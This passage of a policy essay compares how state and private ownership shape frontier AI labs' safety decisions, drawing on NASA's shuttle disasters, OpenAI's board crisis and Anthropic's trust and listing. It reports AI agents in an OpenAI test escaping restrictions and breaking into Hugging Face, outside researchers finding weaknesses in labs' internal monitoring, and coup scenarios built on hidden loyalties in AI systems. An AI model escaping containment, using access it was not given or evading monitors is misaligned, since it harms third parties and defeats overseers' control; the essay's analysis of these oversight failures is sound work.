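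The second was Columbia, in February 2003. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage. Managers didn't pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up as it returned. The investigating board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It criticised the safety organisation's dependence on the shuttle programme for money, which made it hard for safety staff to challenge the programme's managers.

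The board also described deadline pressure at NASA, which had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds. NASA had told Congress and the White House that it would keep to a schedule, although it had no shareholders and no rival in flying shuttles.

Thiokol's part in the Challenger decision suggests a risk for contractor-operated labs. A contractor's engineers may be legally independent of the government, but its managers want to keep the contract. If the government wants a model released by a certain date, a contractor running a state-owned AI lab might find it as hard to refuse as Thiokol did.

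### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar failure in 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. When a security problem arose in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen. Testing resumed, and the break-in followed within days.

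As at NASA, some employees had information that the people making the decision lacked. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to pass on a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule helps because staff don't have to persuade a manager who has a deadline. A government lab could adopt the same rule, but it would have to exempt those decisions from its usual chain of approvals.

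California has sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

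If every company is in a hurry, they may all have the same bad habits. But government bodies can have the problem too, since the UK's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, also had a containment failure.

OpenAI's safety staff may also have become less independent. In August the company dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety work among teams can make more people take it seriously, but it can also leave safety staff answering to the managers whose plans they ought to question, an arrangement the Columbia board criticized at NASA.

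In October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that researchers trying to get around OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). The findings count against OpenAI's monitoring but somewhat in favour of its culture, because it let outsiders look for faults and publish what they found. A similar exercise that METR published in March found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, so OpenAI's may be no worse than its rivals'.

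### Investigating and stopping

After Challenger, President Reagan appointed an independent commission within days, and NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years. OpenAI began by reviewing its own incident, with outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee, while executives at other AI companies demanded details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026). The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

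METR wants independent investigations of this kind to look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that investigators would need deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*. An outsider would be especially useful where the parties disagree. For example, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its published account that its own monitoring led to the discovery.

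A government doesn't need to own a lab to investigate it this way. President Carter appointed a commission after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear power station. American officials also investigate every crash of a privately owned airliner. AI companies have escaped such inquiries mainly because no law yet requires them.

Ownership may matter more for how long a lab can pause its work. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, but by late August it was already resuming some research. Some safety experts thought its own policies should have required it to pause development of the models involved, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI could lose customers to Anthropic or Google with every month of delay. NASA could ground the shuttle for two years without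 going bankrupt. A public lab with secure funding could also pause for that long, unless its government believed a foreign rival would use the time to get ahead.

### The price of speaking out

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

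A government agency couldn't use shares to threaten its staff because they have none. Federal employees in the United States also have legal protection when they report a substantial danger to public safety, though they must use official channels if the information is secret. At a private lab, shares can discourage criticism even without a formal agreement, because an employee with $10 million in the company's stock may hesitate to publish something that would lower its price.

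The state has a different way to punish critics, by revoking their security clearances. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. He lost his influence over nuclear policy, and the Energy Department didn't annul the decision until 2022. Researchers who lose a clearance can't do classified work for any employer, whereas those who criticise a private lab can usually find work at another.

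Private contractors can punish dissent for the government or against its wishes. After Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, told the Challenger commission about the argument the night before the launch, the company demoted him. Members of Congress threatened Thiokol's government contracts, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. He had more protection than most employees would have, because he had testified in a famous case and his employer depended on public money.

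### What changes with the owner

Close supervision of spending is probably the clearest effect of state ownership. Legislators are responsible for public money, and they and the press blame officials much more readily for a scandal than for research that arrives a year late. This pressure is most direct at a government agency. It should be weaker at a contractor-operated lab, though the Energy Department's laboratories show that this protection can weaken over time. The pressure might be lowest at a state-owned company with its own board and revenue, at least until the company lost money or embarrassed a minister.

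Ownership also changes what employees risk by speaking out, since a company can threaten to take away their shares and a government can threaten to revoke their security clearance. Ownership doesn't seem to be why labs ignore warnings. NASA and OpenAI had different owners, but both had a schedule to keep and both failed to get important information to the people in charge. A lab's secrecy depends mainly on whether it has a rival, and its patience depends mainly on how long its funding lasts.

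A government can make a state-run lab move quickly if it wants to. The Manhattan Project went from its creation to the first nuclear test in just under three years because wartime leaders gave its director, General Leslie Groves, money and authority that no peacetime laboratory director has. A national AI lab might therefore start with the Energy Department's layers of approval and lose them as soon as its government decided it was in a race. Some of those layers only cause delay, but others may be the checks that a public lab was supposed to provide, and a government in a hurry might not distinguish between them.

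## Do private labs' ownership structures constrain their decisions?

A government that thinks it is in a race can order a public lab to drop its safety checks. Private labs face similar pressure from investors and competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal structures to resist it. Google DeepMind asked its owner for such a structure and didn't get one, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a weak version and gave it up. The table shows the four labs' structures at the end of 2026.

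| Lab | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the lab's chief executive | What the directors must consider | Has anyone used these powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its mission; on safety, only the mission | An earlier board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the other three | The company's board | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its mission | The trust has appointed directors, but there is no known case of it removing one |
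| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders choose Alphabet's board | Alphabet's management | Alphabet and its shareholders | Google refused the lab's request for more independence |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, chiefly Musk, choose SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board | SpaceX and its shareholders | No known case |

### What a public benefit duty requires

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that this status requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

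Schneier and Sanders write that both companies are in theory bound to put their mission above profit. For Anthropic, this overstates the duty. The law requires its directors to balance the mission against profit but doesn't set how much weight each gets, so directors could comply whether they delayed a risky model for six months or released it at once. Delaware courts will accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve.

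Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and in a private company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, 2 per cent would have been worth $35 billion, so the listing allowed far more people to sue, probably including many employees once they have turned their options into shares. But a shareholder who thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety could sue under the same rule, and either kind of case would be hard to win.

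The status isn't permanent either. By default, a Delaware company can drop it if the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting stock agrees, though its charter can set stricter conditions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the non-profit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AI that benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

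On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). An independent review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode therefore tested whether the board could dismiss a chief executive, and only indirectly whether it could put safety ahead of profit.

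OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of what made the company valuable could leave with him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so staff who moved could have resumed their work fairly quickly. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman.

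Suppose OpenAI was worth 100 to its mission under Altman, 110 under a chief executive whom the directors trusted more, and 10 if most of the staff left. If p is the probability that the staff would stay, dismissing Altman made sense only if:

110p + 10(1 − p) > 100

This requires p to be above 0.9. On 17 November the directors may have believed p was that high, but they couldn't have believed it after nine in ten employees signed the letter.

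The directors could still have held out and let the company collapse. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that this could be consistent with the mission. But OpenAI's staff would then have done much the same work at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no control over them.

In Hart and colleagues' model, L is the share of a project's value that leaves with the manager. L might have been low for any one OpenAI researcher, but it was close to 1 for the staff acting together. A government that owned OpenAI would have faced the same threat of the staff leaving together, though it could also have pressed Microsoft not to hire them.

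The directors weakened their position by giving the staff almost no explanation. A board that could show employees evidence of a serious danger might keep more of their support, so the 2023 defeat doesn't prove that every such board would lose.

### OpenAI since the recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has only a 26 per cent stake, but it can appoint and remove every director of the business under an agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety tests. OpenAI has also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security, the directors will consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against other interests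 as they usually must.

State governments therefore helped write these rules and can help enforce them, without owning any of the company. They had this influence because state attorneys general supervise charities. No charity controls Anthropic, so state governments have less influence over it.

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he chooses normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. To intervene, the foundation's committee has to learn of a problem and be willing to overrule the decision. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it isn't clear that the committee would have ordered a pause if the executives had wanted to continue.

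Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier plans, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director only of the foundation, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

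The foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $220 billion at the valuation implied by the company's reported offer of shares to the government in July. A safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion. OpenAI replies that a more successful company gives the foundation more to spend on good causes. That is true, but the stake also gives the foundation a reason to be lenient with the company, as Sanders and Schneier feared a government shareholder would be.

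OpenAI's recapitalisation made the foundation's rights clearer, but the company's researchers can still threaten to leave together, and several rich companies would hire them. That threat defeated the board in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board crisis. They later gave power over Anthropic's board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is meant to help directors balance profit and the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

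The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Its members then were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. This protects them from investors but makes it hard for anyone outside the trust to replace trustees who do their job badly.

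The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas academic, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's rules specify more clearly who can stop a release, though Anthropic's do more to separate the people who choose directors from the company's profits.

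The trust's majority also depends on filling its four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, found that one had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably couldn't have used this vote to save his own job, but he might have used it to approve a release that the trust's directors opposed.

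It is unclear how easily shareholders could change the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also criticised this secrecy a few days before the prospectus came out.

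Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees receive a special class of shares with no financial value that carries votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given formal power to its founders and staff, the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. Altman and his colleagues had to threaten to wreck the company, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could win a similar dispute by voting. This should make a crisis less destructive, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree and are wrong, perhaps because they all own shares. The trust would have a much better chance if the staff sided with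 it against the founders.

### How the listing changed control

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust elected four directors, holders of common stock elected two, and outside investors with preferred shares elected one. The trust still elects four, but the outside investors lost the right to elect their own director. The founders and the holders of ordinary voting shares now elect the other three, and the founders have a majority of the votes.

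Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the general vote through a single share with no financial value. The share belongs to a company they own and always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. All other voting shares together carry 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic sells. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Anthropic's leaders had not had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

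Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of Anthropic but still a majority of the general vote. Giving away most of the money weakens their personal reason to seek profit, but a founder with ambitious plans for charity may also want a high share price.

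No single founder controls the special share. Unless most founders agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that shareholders can't, in a single year, replace all the directors they elect.

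The founders also have some influence over who joins the trust. Stock-exchange rules normally require an independent committee to nominate directors, but Anthropic has an exemption because the trust controls most of its board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on its nominating committee, which also receives advance notice of new trustees. Under the published rules, she can't veto them through the committee, but she can object before the trustees make an appointment.

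Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. Companies give such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning gives Anthropic more freedom to sacrifice profit but doesn't oblige it to.

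### Labs inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons or surveillance, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board, though it never disclosed the members. The founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

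DeepMind had a weak bargaining position because it had already sold itself to Google, had lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year for much of that time, and depended on Google's computers. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company, and investors who disliked it could invest elsewhere.

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and gave the combined lab a central role in building its products. In February 2025, Google dropped a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. A promise to a division can last only as long as the parent company wants to keep it. Outside shareholders in Alphabet, which owns Google, have little say over such decisions because its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held slightly more than half of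 the votes in 2025.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. xAI merged with his social network, X, in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX has since gone public with a share structure that leaves Musk in control.

xAI's public benefit status seems to have made little difference, because Musk controlled the company with and without it. xAI is a useful comparison for Anthropic, whose founders also control the general vote. The main difference is that a trust, rather than the founders, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors.

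### Have market incentives captured the labs?

Schneier and Sanders argue that people who feared what Google and Meta would do with AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the same market incentives then turned both labs into giant companies that protect investors' money. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. It began as a non-profit, then took investment with capped returns, then removed the cap. OpenAI says it did this because frontier research costs far more than donors would ever give.

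Outside shareholders don't choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, so if market pressure controls these labs' decisions, it must do so by some means other than choosing a majority of the board.

Debt and other commitments may constrain a private lab's decisions. According to Zinner, by November Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within the twelve months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If a long safety pause drove its customers away, it would still owe the $70.7 billion.

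Anthropic's share sales brought in about $117 billion after costs, and Mowshowitz puts the cash it already had at $131 billion. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, even with no revenue, although the payments may well grow. The listing has therefore probably made it easier for Anthropic's directors to refuse a profitable but dangerous release in the next year or two, even though it looks like giving in to the market.

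Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, and neither has a general vote. But suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that the contracts show no sign that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. These contracts would matter most if the company ran short of money.

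Competition with other labs is a stronger pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that rivals will beat Anthropic if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does. A trust can protect directors from investors who want higher profits next quarter, but directors who believe a less careful company will win if they stop still have a reason to continue.

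Anthropic says it has already given up business for its mission. In its filing, it says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also restricted Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected users. Restricting Mythos looks like a real sacrifice, at least for a few months. The decision about image and video generators is harder to judge, since a company short of computing power might make more money by concentrating on coding tools anyway.

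Anthropic's managers also wanted to make both decisions. The decisions are evidence that the founders care about safety, which counts against the charge of complete capture, but they don't show that the trust can restrain the founders. A case in which the trust's directors blocked a profitable release over the founders' objections would be evidence of that. No such case is publicly known, perhaps because the trust has never needed to act or because the founders consider its views before they decide.

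The same is true of Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The company's leaders made that choice, and since the listing, ordinary shareholders have been unable to vote them out for either refusing again or changing their minds and signing the contract. Only the board could prevent them from signing.

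## Would public ownership make a lab more accountable?

Neither ordinary shareholders nor the public can vote out the people who run Anthropic. A state-run lab would answer to voters, but only indirectly. In the United States, voters choose a president and Congress, the president appoints a cabinet secretary, the secretary's department supervises an agency or a contractor, and a director there instructs the researchers. Someone at each step can question or stop what happens below them, provided they know about it.

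### From voters to researchers

| Who oversees whom | Main tools | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters oversee the president and Congress | Elections, the press, freedom-of-information requests | Voters can't judge work they don't know about, and officials can refuse to release classified records |
| Congress oversees the department | Budgets, hearings, subpoenas, Senate confirmation, audits by the Government Accountability Office | Only some members and a few cleared staff see the details |
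| The department oversees the director | Dismissal, contract terms, inspections, an inspector general | Fewer inspectors have clearance, and they can't publish everything they find |
| The director oversees the researchers | Instructions, internal reviews, staff reports of danger | Staff can't discuss their worries with outside experts |
| Courts oversee all of them | Lawsuits by people with a legal grievance | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret, which may end the case |

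Elections are the weakest of these tools. A voter has to judge a president on everything from taxes to wars with a single vote. A second-term president can't run again, and labs release new models every few months, far more often than elections are held. The budget is a much stronger tool, because Congress can bar a lab from spending its funding on a particular kind of work.

Freedom-of-information law makes a government agency easier to hold accountable than a private lab. Anyone can ask an American agency for its records and sue if it refuses, whereas a company can ignore such a request. The law also covers government-controlled corporations, but a minority stake like the one in Intel doesn't bring a company under it. At a contractor-operated lab, the contractor may own some of the records, and the public usually can't obtain those.

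Several of the other tools depend on the president's goodwill. Inspectors general, for example, investigate waste and wrongdoing inside federal departments. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

Suing the government is also harder than suing a company. People who lived downwind of American nuclear tests in the 1950s sued over their cancers, and in 1984 a judge found the government negligent in 10 of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed the decision three years later because federal law protects the government from claims over its policy choices. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly four decades after the first tests in Nevada.

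California's lawsuit against OpenAI would face a similar obstacle if OpenAI were a federal agency, because a state generally needs Congress's consent to penalise the federal government. In 1992, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Energy Department didn't have to pay Ohio fines for past pollution violations at a uranium plant. Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste violations later that year, but it would have to pass a similar law for AI.

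### Protection for whistleblowers

Overseers depend on information from staff, so it matters whether a researcher can safely report a danger. In 2026, American law gives civil servants who do unclassified work better protection than most employees of private labs have. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers to public safety, lawbreaking and gross mismanagement. Civil servants can also take these reports to a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

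Enforcing these rights can take years. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him in 2006, and he didn't win at the Supreme Court until 2015. The office that investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers is itself part of the executive branch, and Trump dismissed its head in February 2025.

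The act doesn't cover staff at intelligence agencies. They can take a concern to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but if their managers punish them for it, they generally can't go to court. A state-run lab inside an intelligence agency would therefore give its researchers much weaker protection than one inside an ordinary science agency.

A separate law protects employees of most federal contractors, and unlike civil servants, they can eventually bring a claim before a jury. This law doesn't cover contractors working for intelligence agencies either.

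For private labs, the most relevant law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns. The law doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper, and an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws against retaliation.

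Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some further protection, because federal law covers staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law would protect an employee who reported the company because they thought it had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who objected only that the company was wrong to accept dangers it had described honestly.

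In Britain, ownership makes less difference to whistleblowers, because the same statute protects them in public and private jobs. A researcher at the AI Security Institute has much the same rights as one at Google DeepMind. But anyone who discloses official secrets without permission risks prosecution, and the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence.

### The case for a public owner

A few companies are making decisions that could affect everybody's work, safety and politics, and most of the people they affect have no say. Wilkins and Tucker treat this as the central issue for public stakes in AI in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (The Nation, 2026). They also complain that the Trump administration bought shares in more than two dozen companies with little public debate. Public ownership can therefore increase the government's power over a company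 without giving the public much more influence.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks companies might welcome a public stake because people no longer trust them. A company that gives up a little equity might avoid harsher regulation or a break-up. If so, the stake would make the company look more legitimate while reducing the outside pressure on it.

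The argument about shareholders is stronger, at least for an agency or a contractor-operated lab. Directors of a public benefit corporation still have to consider their shareholders' financial interests. A government agency has no shareholders, so it could hold back a profitable model, or give a useful safety method to its rivals, without justifying the lost income to investors. But a government that owns a company may expect dividends from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel stake partly as a better return for taxpayers than a grant, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid.

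Public ownership could also improve security, because a government can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence agencies to catch spies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) pointed out that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

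Companies' security may have improved since 2024, and governments don't always keep secrets well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb while the army was guarding the site. A government can also protect a lab it doesn't own, and Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of security.

Belfield wants the United States and its allies to build frontier AI jointly, in partnership with companies. He thinks such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by big technology companies or by a single state.

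### When the owner is also the regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of having one government body both promote and regulate a technology. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take nuclear weapons and research out of military control. It owned the weapons laboratories and had civilian leaders, so on paper it was very accountable. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations while making sure the stations were safe.

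In the 1960s the commission asked John Gofman, a scientist at its Livermore laboratory, to study how radiation affects health. He and his colleague Arthur Tamplin concluded in 1969 that if the whole population received the dose the rules allowed, thousands more people would die of cancer each year. The commission disputed their figures. Tamplin then lost most of his staff, which both men regarded as retaliation.

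In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor from melting down. Some of its own experts testified that they weren't confident the systems would work as the rules assumed. The joint congressional committee that was supposed to check the commission had become one of nuclear power's strongest supporters.

The courts were better at holding the Atomic Energy Commission to account. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was making a mockery of a new environmental law, and ordered it to consider the environment properly when licensing reactors. In 1974 Congress passed a law splitting the commission in two. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over supervising civilian reactors, and another agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons.

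One reply to the objection is to let one body own the lab and another regulate it. Britain could do this by keeping the AI Security Institute separate from any lab that trained frontier models. But the 1974 split didn't put the weapons laboratories under the new regulator. The Energy Department still supervises nuclear safety at its own sites, and an independent board that Congress created in 1988 can make recommendations but can't fine anyone.

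Even a separate regulator may go easier on a public body. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private organisations complied with American laws on clean air and drinking water. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. Taxpayers pay for a fine on a public body, and the body's managers can complain to politicians who may also control the regulator's budget.

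Kalash, like Sanders and Schneier, thinks a government with shares in AI companies might regulate them less strictly, and he applies this even to small stakes. He has no data on AI companies to support this. Governments already lose money when a company's profits fall, because they tax profits, and a stake would add to that loss. The American corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so if a safety rule costs a profitable company a dollar, the government loses about 21 cents. If the government also owned 5 per cent of the company, it would lose about 25 cents in total, and if it owned half, as Senator Sanders proposes, it would lose about 60.

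On these figures, the 5 per cent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would barely change the government's financial interest, while a 50 per cent stake would nearly triple it. But a president who had announced a stake as a personal triumph might protect the company even if the sums were small.

Kalash would put any stake in a separate public fund, limit or suspend its voting rights, and keep it away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would also forbid automatic rescues and special treatment in government contracts. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would prevent the public from using its shares to influence the company. A passive stake could pay citizens a dividend without making the lab more accountable to them.

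### Could a government misuse its own lab?

Governments usually need many people to carry out an illegal order. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and someone can warn the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that very capable AI could remove this protection in three ways. A leader could make an AI workforce loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

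Forethought's summary of its paper *AI-enabled coups* lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. A state-run lab could put all three in one chain of command. A president who commanded the army would also appoint the lab's director, and could order the lab to keep its best model secret from Congress. If AI agents replaced many of the researchers and officials, fewer people would be able to object.

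Private ownership doesn't remove the danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model before anyone else and use it to gain power. Voters can't remove that executive, and the company's board may not know what is happening. But an executive has no army, and the government would still have police, courts and, probably, models from other labs. A state-run lab would reduce the risk of a rogue executive, but it would offer less protection than private labs against a rogue president.

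The second protection is also limited, since a president may need only one willing lab. Suppose there are four private labs and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing an improper request. If they decide independently, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one agrees. If the state owns the lab, the president can dismiss a director who refuses and appoint another. If each director also has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, a president willing to try four directors has the same 59 per cent chance of success, and one willing to try ten has an 89 per cent chance.

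But firing people attracts attention. When President Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, his attorney general resigned rather than do it, and the deputy also refused. The third official obeyed, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. A president would find it much easier to replace the directors of a secret lab if the public had never heard of them.

For AI projects, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. All of this could be done with a public lab if private labs continued alongside it, but if a single national lab absorbed the others, the government would have no other provider to buy from.

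Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* very tentatively reaches a similar conclusion, that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

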